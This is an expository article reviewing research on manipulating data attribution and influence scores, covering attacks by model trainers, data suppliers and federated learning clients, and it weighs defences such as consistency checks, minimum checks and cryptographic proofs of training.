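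The theorem covers every logistic regression model, however inaccurate, so increasing the distance $C$ would not help the attacker. Yadav and colleagues conclude that resistance to manipulation can be a property of the data rather than the model. But the theorem proves only that such data exist. It doesn't show how common they are in real data sets or how to recognise them, so a bank could not use it to decide which of its records are safe. As noted earlier, reversing the sign of the scores makes the mirror the example that no model can promote.

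The theorem also does not prove that the failed attacks were impossible. Starting the search from additional points raised the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 80 to 90 per cent when accuracy did not matter. At least some of the earlier attacks therefore failed because the search missed a solution, and a better search might succeed with some of the remaining targets.

### Multiplying every weight by the same number

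The second attack has no particular target. It interferes with Li and Liu's fairness method, which uses influence scores from a base model to reweight the training data before training a new model. The method uses the scores to find the smallest total change in the examples' weights that is predicted to remove the unfairness without raising the loss. An attacker who supplies the base model can distort the scores, making the new model less fair than it would otherwise have been.

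The attacker multiplies all the weights of the base model by the same positive number, such as 3. Logistic regression predicts one label when its weighted sum of the features is positive and the other when it is negative. The multiplication doesn't change the sum's sign, so the predicted labels and accuracy stay the same. But it does change the model's confidence, which influence scores depend on.

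A model with one feature, $x$, and one weight can show the effect. The size of an example's gradient is $q\,|x|$, where $q$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Suppose the attacker changes the weight from 1 to 3.

| Example | Feature $x$ | Predicted label | Gradient size, weight 1 | Gradient size, weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Correct | 0.269 | 0.047 |
| B | 0.3 | Wrong | 0.172 | 0.213 |
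| C | 0.3 | Correct | 0.128 | 0.087 |

When the weight rises from 1 to 3, the model becomes more confident in all its predictions. The probability it gives to the wrong label for A falls from 26.9 to 4.7 per cent, so A's gradient shrinks. The model is mistaken about B, and the probability it gives to the wrong label there rises from 57 to 71 per cent, so B's gradient grows and overtakes A's.

With a single weight, the Hessian and the test gradient multiply every example's gradient by the same number, so A's influence is larger than B's in one model and smaller in the other. Only the order by size reverses. A and B pull the weight in opposite directions, so one helps the test prediction and the other harms it in both models. The order can also reverse between two helpful examples. A and C pull the weight in the same direction, and A has more influence than C at weight 1 but less at weight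 3.

Yadav and colleagues tested the attack on census income data, comparing groups by gender, on reoffending data, comparing them by race, and on German loan data, comparing them by age. They measured fairness by the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the rate of positive predictions. If a bank approved 70 per cent of older applicants and 50 per cent of younger ones, the gap would be 20 percentage points.

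On all three data sets, the attack widened the gap in the final models, by as much as 16 per cent (presumably percentage points, since the gap is a difference between two percentages). Their test accuracy was similar to that of models trained without the attack. The gap did not grow steadily as the multiplier increased, because the multiplier affects the gap only after the method solves an optimisation problem and retrains the model.

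The 16 per cent figure is the worst result across several multipliers, but it is still relevant because an attacker can try many multipliers and use the most harmful one. The loan test set had only 200 people, however, so changing a few decisions can noticeably change the measured gap. If one group had 50 members, each additional approval in it would move the gap by 2 percentage points.

This attack needs far less skill than the first one. Anyone who can edit the base model can carry it out without seeing the training data or calculating a gradient. It is also easier to notice if someone checks the model's probabilities as well as its labels. In the one-feature model, the estimated probability for A's correct label rises from 73 to 95 per cent. A model with such inflated confidence would be wrong more often than its probabilities imply, and comparing them with actual outcomes should reveal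 this.

### Exposing invented scores

If the contractor both trains the model and calculates the scores, he might simply invent the numbers. Yadav and colleagues propose a test for this. It relies on the fact that, for a fixed model and training example, the influence score is a linear function of the test gradient:

$$\mathcal I(z,z_{\text{test}})=\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top c_z,\qquad c_z=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

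The auditor knows the model but doesn't need the Hessian. For a model with $d$ parameters, the auditor chooses $d$ test examples whose gradients are linearly independent, asks for their scores, and solves for $c_z$. The auditor can then predict the score for any other test example and compare it with the one the calculator returns. In the one-feature model, a single score is enough. If a training example has the score $s$ for a test example with a gradient of −0.269, its score for a test example with a gradient of 0.172 must be about $-0.64s$.

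Arbitrary numbers would almost certainly fail this comparison. A pass shows that the scores are consistent with one another across test examples, but not that $c_z$ came from the right Hessian and training gradient, so a consistent distortion could go undetected. The test also cannot detect the two attacks described by Yadav and colleagues, because scores computed honestly from an altered model satisfy the equation exactly.

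The auditor would also have to create more test images, because CIFAR-10 has 10,000 and even the smallest of the three image classifiers has about 20,000 parameters. The study's own software estimated the scores with LiSSA, which introduces random errors, so the auditor would have to tolerate small differences to avoid rejecting unmanipulated scores.

### Checking that the model is at a minimum

The influence formula assumes that the model minimises the training loss. An auditor can test this assumption by calculating the gradient of the training loss, which should be zero. In the example with three numbers, the gradient is 0 at the honest estimate of 3 and 2 at the false estimate of 5, so the auditor would detect the change.

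Logistic regression with a fixed penalty on large weights has only one minimum, so the gradient of the loss is non-zero at any other set of parameters. This includes the parameters a trainer produces by moving a target up the ranking or by multiplying all the weights. An auditor who had the training data and the exact loss could therefore detect both attacks, unless the changes were too small to distinguish from incomplete training. Retraining the model, which takes little time for logistic regression, would also reveal them.

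But the check has to include the choice of penalty. In a model with one feature, a stronger penalty gives a smaller weight. If the best weight without a penalty is above 3, one penalty puts the minimum at 3 and a stronger penalty puts it at 1. A trainer who can choose the penalty can get either weight by training honestly, and either model will pass the check. The bank can prevent this by fixing the penalty before training starts.

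The check is much weaker for deep networks. Developers usually stop training before reaching a minimum, so an honestly trained model may fail, and an auditor who allows for early stopping also gives a dishonest trainer some room to manipulate the scores. Deep networks also have many minima. Yadav and colleagues suspect that influence scores are vulnerable because models can behave almost identically while depending on different training examples. If several such models are at minima, the check can't identify which one the trainer should have delivered. Yadav and colleagues suggest the check as a plausible defence but did not test it.

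### Proving how the training was done

Their other suggestion is a cryptographic proof of training. The trainer first publishes a commitment to the training data, which hides the data but prevents anyone from replacing them later. After training, the trainer produces a proof that the delivered model results from running a declared procedure on the committed data. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard claim of such proofs. The proof can be zero-knowledge, meaning it reveals nothing about the hidden data except that the claim is true.

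A contractor who trained a model honestly and then altered its weights could not produce a valid proof, because the altered model would not be the result of the declared procedure. He could declare the alteration as part of the procedure, but that would defeat the alteration's purpose, because an auditor could see it. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), such proofs don't hide the training process.

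The proof doesn't establish that the declared procedure was reasonable, that the committed data were genuine, or that anyone calculated the influence scores correctly. A trainer could still run several acceptable procedures, with different penalties or stopping times, and deliver the model whose ranking suits an ally.

Computing time is the main obstacle for larger models. The early practical protocols were largely limited to models such as logistic regression. Liang and colleagues cite a later protocol that takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image network. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take more than three months.

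To avoid this burden, Liang and colleagues have the trainer prove only how well a finished language model performs. The trainer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the test texts. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model of 13 billion. But the attacker that Yadav and colleagues describe tries to preserve performance, so the proof would confirm that the altered model is accurate and provide little protection for its influence scores. It might expose inflated confidence, since the auditor can ask for the loss rather than the accuracy.

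A proof can also cover the scores instead of the training. Wang and colleagues' ZK-Value system proves that payments follow from committed data and an agreed formula, and anyone can check the proof in less than five seconds. This is a much stronger guarantee than the test for invented scores. The formula gives Shapley values for a rule that classifies each case by similar examples, so the market operator has no trained model to alter. The scores therefore measure the data's value to that rule, which may differ from their value to the model the buyer trains.

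### What is known about larger models

Yadav and colleagues described logistic regression as a starting point and left large models to future research. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested a trainer's attack on the influence scores of a deep network. Do and colleagues tested image networks, but they used a different score and the attackers were sellers. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* concerns participants in shared training rather than a trainer in charge of the whole model.

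Some evidence suggests that deep networks would be vulnerable. Heo and colleagues changed the saliency maps of large image networks with little loss of accuracy. Influence scores depend on different derivatives, but a trainer may well be able to change them with little loss of accuracy too.

The attacker would also need far more computation, because the calculation that took two minutes for 206,000 parameters would have to handle billions. He would have to predict which attribution method the buyer will use, since a change designed to raise an example's ranking under one method might do nothing under another. Schoenegger and Roth found little agreement between the rankings that different methods produce for language models.

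The existing experiments therefore cover the models for which an auditor has the best defences. A bank that suspects its contractor of altering a logistic regression can train its own copy and compare the two. The buyer of a large language model usually can't afford to train a copy, and two honest training runs could give different influence rankings anyway.

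## Data suppliers who alter their data to raise their scores

Someone who only supplies data has much less power than a contractor who trains the model. A credit agency that sells records to the bank can choose what to send, but it cannot change the model, the test set or the scoring formula, and it usually cannot see them. It could try to raise its score by copying records, and studies published between 2024 and 2026 tested several other methods. The suppliers in these studies made slight changes to real images, submitted pictures with no recognisable content, or added invented examples to a training run that they shared with others. Their scores rose in most of the tests, but there is much less evidence about whether their data became more useful.

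### Competing for the top 100 places

Wang and colleagues considered a developer who updates a model regularly and buys new data for each update. The developer keeps a set of validation examples and, for each one, pays a fixed amount for the 100 training examples with the highest scores. (High scores mean helpful here.) A supplier's income depends on its share of these places:

$$c=\frac{1}{100\,|V|}\sum_{v\in V}m(v),$$

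where $V$ is the set of validation examples and $m(v)$ is the number of the supplier's examples in the top 100 for $v$. The total payment is fixed, so one supplier's gain comes from the others.

In the main image experiments, the developer started with 10,000 training images, then added 900 from honest suppliers and 100 from the attacker. The attacker made barely visible changes to genuine images and left the labels alone. It had no access to the other suppliers' data, the validation images, the model's weights or the scores. But the developer kept the old training data, so an alteration that worked against the old model was likely to work against the new one.

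The first method, the Shadow Attack, uses knowledge of the developer's data and training procedure. The attacker trains 50 stand-in models on similar data and adjusts its images to score highly on them. The second, the Outlier Attack, works because unusual examples tend to get high scores. The attacker changes each image to make the current model less confident in the correct label. This requires only the model's predictions for inputs the attacker chooses, which any supplier can get if the developer offers the model to the public.

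The table shows the attacker's share of the paid places before and after each attack, and its payment afterwards as a percentage of the honest payment. Digits is a small set of handwritten numerals, and NanoGPT is a small language model trained on Shakespeare.

| Model and data | Attribution method | Shadow: share (%) | Shadow: payment level | Outlier: share (%) | Outlier: payment level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
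| Logistic regression, MNIST | Influence functions | 0.98 → 4.77 | 456% | 0.98 → 6.31 | 644% |
| Simple network, Digits | Data Shapley | 1.52 → 4.35 | 286% | 1.12 → 2.18 | 195% |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | TRAK | 1.12 → 4.67 | 417% | 1.12 → 6.68 | 596% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | TRAK | 0.95 → 2.13 | 217% | 0.95 → 1.76 | 185% |
| NanoGPT, Shakespeare | TRAK | not tested | not tested | 0.35 → 0.92 | 263% |

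If the developer paid out $1 million in the first setting, the attacker would earn $9,800 for 100 unaltered images and $63,100 for the same images after the Outlier Attack.

A level of 644 per cent means 6.4 times the honest payment. According to the paper's abstract, the Shadow Attack raises payments "by at least 200%", which would mean at least tripling them. But the smallest result in the main experiments was 206 per cent of the honest level, or about double, when the attacker used ResNet-9 stand-ins for a ResNet-18. In a further test, with more original images in the ResNet-18's training data, the level was 161.5 per cent. The printed figures for the first setting also conflict, since shares of 0.98 and 4.77 per cent imply a level of 487 per cent rather than 456. A final share of 4.47 per cent would give 456, so one digit may be wrong.

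Some of the largest ratios in the paper come from very small honest payments. With 15,000 original MNIST images instead of 10,000, the Shadow Attack raised the payment to 31 times its honest level, but only from 0.02 to 0.62 per cent of the places. The Shadow Attack's results on Tiny ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, are more impressive. The attacker supplied only 100 of 60,000 images but raised its share from 0.09 to 1.81 per cent.

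To test whether the careful choice of changes mattered, Wang and colleagues added random noise of the same size in three of the settings. The attacker's share hardly changed on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, noise alone raised the payment to about 132 per cent of its honest level, an increase more than a third as large as the Outlier Attack's. They made no such comparison for Digits or Shakespeare.

Keeping the model's weights secret gave the developer little protection. An attacker with full access to them raised the payment to 662 per cent of its honest level for logistic regression and 234 per cent for ResNet-18, not much more than the Outlier Attack achieved without that access. The attacker did not need to know the attribution method either. On Digits, both attacks raised the payment to between 195 and 286 per cent of its honest level, whether the developer used Data Shapley, TRAK or influence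 functions.

### Why unusual examples score highly

Influence and TRAK scores tend to be larger in magnitude for examples the model fits badly. If an alteration lowers the correct label's probability $p$ from 0.99 to 0.90, the factor $1-p$ in the TRAK score rises from 0.01 to 0.10. A wrong label would also produce a large gradient, but the example would then tend to harm predictions and get a negative score. The Outlier Attack therefore changes the image and keeps the correct label.

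The attacker makes its changes using the old model, but the developer calculates payments on a new model that has trained on the altered images. The new model might fit them well, and their gradients would then shrink. Wang and colleagues prove a theorem that limits this effect. If $\theta$ is the old model, $\theta'$ the retrained one and $z'$ the altered example, then

$$\tau(z',v;\theta')=\tau(z',v;\theta)+O(1/n),$$

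where $\tau$ is the influence score and $n$ the number of training examples. The scores of the unaltered examples also change only by an amount of order $1/n$.

Estimating a mean illustrates the theorem. With the sign reversed so that more helpful values score higher, a training value $x$ has the score $(t-m)(x-m)$, where $t$ is the test value and $m$ is the mean. Suppose 1,000 training values have a mean of 3 and the test value is 4. A supplier's value of 3.5 scores 0.5. If the supplier changes it to 6, it scores 3 on the old model. Retraining moves the mean to 3.0025 and lowers the score to 2.99. With only 10 training values, the mean would move to 3.25 and the score would drop to 2.06.

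Suppose the supplier had instead changed 3.5 to 0. The score would have been −3 on the old model and about −3.01 after retraining, and the theorem covers this case too. It shows that a score on the old model carries over to the new one, but not that the alteration raises the score. Wang and colleagues give only an informal argument for that, which is that a larger gradient tends to increase the influence. A larger gradient increases the size of a score, but the score may be negative. The evidence that the attacks raise payments comes from the experiments.

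The payment rule may explain why size alone helps. An example earns a payment for each validation image where it reaches the top 100, and loses nothing where it is harmful. Suppose an example needs a score of 2 to reach the top 100, but scores 1 for one validation image and −1 for another, so it earns nothing. If an alteration triples both scores, the example earns one payment, although its total influence is still zero.

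The theorem also assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature never falls below some positive number $m$. Only the logistic regression in the first setting comes close to meeting this assumption. In the proof, the bound on the error grows as $1/m^3$, so halving $m$ makes the bound eight times as large. When several examples change, the error is of order $k/n$, where $k$ counts every new or altered example. With 1,000 new images among 11,000, $k/n$ is 1/11, compared with 1/11,000 when only one example changes.

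### What the developer gets for the higher payment

Wang and colleagues do not report how accurate the models were before and after the attacks, so it is unclear whether the alterations changed the images' value. They might have added some value, since developers use similar images in adversarial training to make networks harder to fool. But 100 such images among 11,000 would probably make little difference, and nothing in the results suggests that the images became six times as useful.

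An example's influence on a model can differ from its value to the model's owner, even when everyone is honest. That value depends on how much the example improves the model and on what similar data would cost elsewhere. The bank may need thousands of ordinary repayment records to predict well, yet each one has little influence because the others contain nearly the same information. Paying only for the highest scores would mean paying little for those records and a lot for a few strange ones.

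### Raising a memorization score

The gap between influence and value is wider for the memorization score, which Do and colleagues attacked in 2025. For a training example with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, the score is

$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(D)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(D\setminus\{i\})}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

Here $A$ is the training procedure, $D$ the data set and $h$ a trained model, which varies from run to run because training is partly random. Suppose 95 per cent of models trained on a past borrower's record classify her correctly, but only 30 per cent of models trained without it do. Her record then has a memorization score of 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65.

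The score requires no test set, which suits a data market whose operator does not know how buyers will use the data. Do and colleagues also cite Feldman's earlier argument that rare examples with high memorization scores can matter a lot for accuracy on other rare cases. But a wrongly recorded default would also score highly, because a model would predict it only after training on the mistake. For the same reason, self-influence, which also measures an example's effect on itself, helps find wrong labels. A market that paid by memorization would therefore reward some bad data even if no seller cheated.

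The sellers in this study could change their images but not the labels, and they did not know which memorization-based score the market used. Do and colleagues tried four alterations. The most effective treated an image as a matrix of numbers and replaced it with its pseudoinverse, a generalised form of the matrix inverse. The resulting image has no recognisable content. The other three alterations were to replace the image with one from a different data set, to move its pixel values as far as possible from the original, and to make a small change that caused a model to misclassify it.

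The table shows how much the pseudoinverse raised the altered images' average memorization score for VGG-11, by the number of images the seller altered. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Data | Honest score | Increase, 10 images | Increase, 100 images | Increase, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| SVHN | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

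The increase gets smaller as the seller alters more images, probably because the models can learn what the altered images have in common. Removing one of them then has less effect, as with the twin defaulters.

These scores came from 100 trained models per run, though the original method requires thousands. A real market would more likely use a substitute that takes less computation, such as how slowly a model becomes confident in an example during training. Substitutes can be easier to manipulate. When the seller of 10 images replaced them with images from another data set, this measure rose by 0.52 to 0.61 for VGG-11, while the memorization score rose by at most 0.08. The networks trained for only 5 or 10 passes through the data and may never have learned to give these unrelated pictures their assigned labels, which would explain why including the pictures made little difference. A market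 using the substitute would still have paid for them.

The small changes that caused misclassification had almost no effect on the substitute scores, although Wang and colleagues raised influence with similar changes. This may be because a minimal change that makes one model misclassify an image doesn't have the same effect on another. Memorization depends on how newly trained models classify an example that was left out of their training data, and most of them may still classify the altered image correctly.

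Pseudoinverses also scored higher than random noise on another substitute, which measures the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. On CIFAR-10, ten pseudoinverses averaged 0.36 and ten noisy images averaged 0.13. On ImageNet, with a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, the pseudoinverse raised the confidence-based score from 0.02 to about 0.87. A similar alteration to news articles raised that score from 0.04 to between 0.39 and 0.61.

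When the training data included pseudoinverses, accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed from that of models trained on unaltered data by at most 1.6 percentage points, and it was lower in six of nine comparisons. Do and colleagues point out that checking test accuracy would therefore not reveal the attack. The figures also suggest that the altered images were almost useless to the buyers, despite their high scores.

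Anyone who looked at these images would notice something wrong. Do and colleagues reply that nobody can inspect a large data set by hand, and that some images that look meaningless to people are still useful for training. Both points are reasonable, but nothing in the accuracy figures suggests that these images were useful.

### Does an accurate model have to be vulnerable?

Do and colleagues also claim, on theoretical grounds, that sellers can always find new examples with high memorization scores if the training procedure is accurate enough and not formally stable.

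A procedure is stable in their sense if changing one training example hardly changes the probability of any result. For every two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example, and every set of results $R$,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in R]+\delta.$$

This is the definition of differential privacy, a guarantee that a trained model reveals little about any single record. It also limits memorization. Removing an example cannot change the probability of a correct answer by much, so its memorization score can be at most $1-e^{-\varepsilon}+\delta$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a negligible $\delta$, no example could score above 0.10, whatever a seller did to it. With $\varepsilon=1$, the limit would be 0.63, which is too high to prevent most of the manipulation in the table above.

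The theorem does not show that accuracy conflicts with resistance to manipulation. Its proof constructs one stable procedure that sometimes gives very inaccurate answers about the population. Showing a conflict would require proving that every procedure with low memorization scores is inaccurate, which is false in general. Suppose borrowers defaulted exactly when they had missed more than three payments, and a program applied this rule whatever data it received. The program would be perfectly accurate, and every example would have a memorization score of zero.

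The theorem's link to the pseudoinverse is also loose. The theorem concerns functions of a data set whose value can change sharply when one record changes. Inverting a number close to zero has this property, since the inverse of 0.01 is 100 and the inverse of 0.001 is 1,000. This similarity gave Do and colleagues the idea for the attack, but the theorem doesn't predict that inverted images will be memorized.

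A weaker version of the claim is plausible. A model that must learn rare cases has to respond strongly to individual examples, and a seller can exploit that response. Private training would weaken the response to every seller's examples, so the bank might also lose accuracy on unusual but genuine borrowers, and honest sellers of rare records would get lower scores. Limiting the size of scores doesn't protect a ranking. If every score lies between 0 and 0.10, an example that rises from 0.01 to 0.09 can still enter the top 100 that a market pays for. The experiments by Do and colleagues used ordinary training, so they did not measure how well private training would work as a defence or how much it would reduce accuracy.

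### A dishonest participant in shared training

In federated learning, several organisations train one model without pooling their data. A server sends the current model to each participant, called a client. Each client trains the model further on its own data and returns the parameter changes, which the server averages. A group of hospitals could train a diagnostic model this way and divide the funding according to each hospital's contribution.

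*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* examines a client that wants a larger share of the credit. Its experiments had ten clients, each with about 3,000 images from only some of the classes. The server scored the clients with a version of the Shapley value that adds up each client's effect on the model's performance over the rounds of training.

The dishonest client mixed a small number of artificial images into its training data, mainly from classes that it lacked. The images came from a generator already trained on pictures of the same kind. The attack works because updates score higher when they cover scarce classes and match the direction of the model's overall progress. In one comparison, a client that only imitated the direction of recent progress rose from tenth place to seventh, and the full attack took it to fourth.

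In the main experiments, the attacker was the client that ranked last when everyone was honest. The table shows the attacker's rank and share of the total score after the attack, and the shared model's accuracy with and without the attack. WRN-28-10 is a wide variant of ResNet.

| Data and model | Rank after attack | Share after attack | Accuracy, honest | Accuracy, attacked | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
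| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2 | 16.8% | 76.8% | 77.6% | +0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 6 | 7.6% | 70.1% | 77.2% | +7.1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 4 | 11.6% | 71.6% | 69.7% | −1.9 |
| FashionMNIST, ResNet-18 | 6 | 7.4% | 73.1% | 72.2% | −0.9 |
| FashionMNIST, WRN-28-10 | 7 | 8.9% | 64.5% | 60.1% | −4.4 |
| FashionMNIST, VGG16 | 5 | 10.7% | 73.2% | 69.6% | −3.6 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 6 | 9.3% | 84.1% | 81.2% | −2.9 |
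| SVHN, WRN-28-10 | 7 | 9.5% | 75.7% | 77.7% | +2.1 |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 6 | 12.6% | 83.5% | 81.1% | −2.4 |

With ten clients, an equal share would be 10 per cent. The attacker's share rose in all nine settings but ended above 10 per cent in only four.

A rise from tenth to seventh is weak evidence of successful manipulation by itself, because the lower ranks are evidently unreliable. In one SVHN test, a client that sent random noise also rose from tenth to seventh, while the model's accuracy fell by 8 points. On FashionMNIST, a client with deliberately wrong labels made the same rise while accuracy fell by almost 13 points. The rise to second place on CIFAR-10 is much stronger evidence.

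According to the paper, the researchers calculated the clients' shares by subtracting the lowest client's score from every score and scaling the results to add up to one. The lowest-scoring client should therefore always have a share of zero, but the paper gives it 5.5 per cent in the first honest run. Also, because the published figures are shares, a client's figure can rise simply because the others' scores fell.

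The paper is also unclear about exactly what the attacker could see. Under its threat model, the attacker cannot see the other clients' updates, but the full algorithm uses the median of those updates. A client without that information might do less well.

### Whether the client earned its higher score

In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, overall accuracy fell in six settings and rose in three, with changes from −4.4 to +7.1 points. The paper's lay summary describes accuracy as "nearly unchanged", and its formal goal allows a small, unspecified tolerance.

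Some of these differences may be due to chance. Two of the paper's tables appear to report the same attack by a client that started in sixth place, but one gives an accuracy of 73.9 per cent and the other 76.9. The gap could be a misprint or a difference between runs. Without several runs for each setting, a change of 2 or 3 points is hard to interpret, though changes of 4 and 7 points are less likely to be due to chance.

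When the model improved, the client may have deserved its higher score, because the scoring rule is supposed to reward clients that make the shared model more accurate. On CIFAR-10 with WRN-28-10, accuracy rose by 7.1 points, and the client moved up from tenth to sixth. Its generator had been trained on other pictures of the same kind, so the artificial images could have taught the model about classes missing from the client's own data.

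The other participants could still object. A hospital that promised records of its own patients and sent invented ones would have broken the agreement, even if the model got better. The other participants might also refuse to pay for images from a generator that the server could have used itself. A score based on accuracy doesn't measure whether a supplier sent what the participants agreed to pay for.

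A higher share is harder to justify when the model's accuracy falls. On FashionMNIST with WRN-28-10, the client rose from tenth to seventh while accuracy fell by 4.4 points. Shapley values add up to the total gain from training, so if the client's value rose while the total fell, the other clients' combined value must have fallen by more than the client's rose.

The client's rank also improved when the researchers used leave-one-out scoring on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. Accuracy had risen slightly in that setting, so the improvement may reflect a real contribution.

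They then adapted Wang and colleagues' attacks to federated learning, with mixed results. The table shows the attacker's final rank for three starting positions.

| Starting rank | Shadow Attack | Outlier Attack | Artificial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

The Outlier Attack lowered the rank of the two clients that started higher. The shared model had an accuracy of 67 to 69 per cent under this attack and 74 to 77 per cent when the attacker used artificial images. An unusual example can strongly influence individual predictions without improving the model, and the score here depended on whether the model improved. Scores that respond to the size of an example's effect are therefore more vulnerable to outliers than scores based on measured accuracy.

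### Defences against altered data

According to the federated study, nobody had yet designed a defence for client scores. The study tested a standard defence against poisoning, in which the server discards updates that are far from most of the others. It caught the attacker in at most 2 per cent of rounds, while picking one of the ten clients at random would have caught it in 10 per cent. The attacker usually escaped because its update resembled the rest. The server would be more likely to discard the update of an honest hospital with unusual patients.

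Wang and colleagues tried two changes that the developer could make. One was data augmentation, which means also training on cropped or distorted copies of each image. The other was paying only for validation images that the model classified correctly. The table gives the attacker's payment as a percentage of what the attacker would be paid for unaltered data.

| Model and data | Attack | No defence | Data augmentation | Correct predictions only |
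|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | Shadow | 456% | 211% | 764% |
| Logistic regression, MNIST | Outlier | 644% | 290% | 546% |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | Shadow | 417% | 614% | 836% |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | Outlier | 596% | 823% | 613% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Shadow | 217% | 821% | 321% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Outlier | 185% | 529% | 206% |

Augmentation more than halved the payment level for logistic regression but raised it for both networks. Paying only for correct predictions did not stop either attack. This rule looks especially harmful in the first row, partly because the honest share was lower there, but the attacker's final share fell from 4.77 to 3.82 per cent.

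Inspecting the data would expose the pseudoinverses, but it would probably miss the barely visible changes that Wang and colleagues made. Cryptographic proofs of payment, such as ZK-Value's, would not help in either case, because the agreed formula does give the altered data high scores.

Changing the payment rule is more promising, though these studies did not test the options. Instead of paying only for the top 100 places, a developer could subtract an example's harmful effects from its helpful ones. This would remove the advantage of examples whose effects are merely erratic, but it would not stop the Shadow Attack, which aims to raise an example's total score over all the validation images. A developer could also stop suppliers from querying the current model before they deliver new data. That would block the Outlier Attack in the form tested, but a company that offers its model to the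 public could hardly do this.

The most direct safeguard would be to train the model with and without all of a supplier's data, and pay the supplier according to the difference in accuracy on examples it has not seen. With ten hospitals, this requires ten extra training runs, and each hospital's data may be a large enough share of the total to affect accuracy measurably. If a supplier provides only 100 of 11,000 images, the difference would usually be smaller than the variation between two training runs on the same data.
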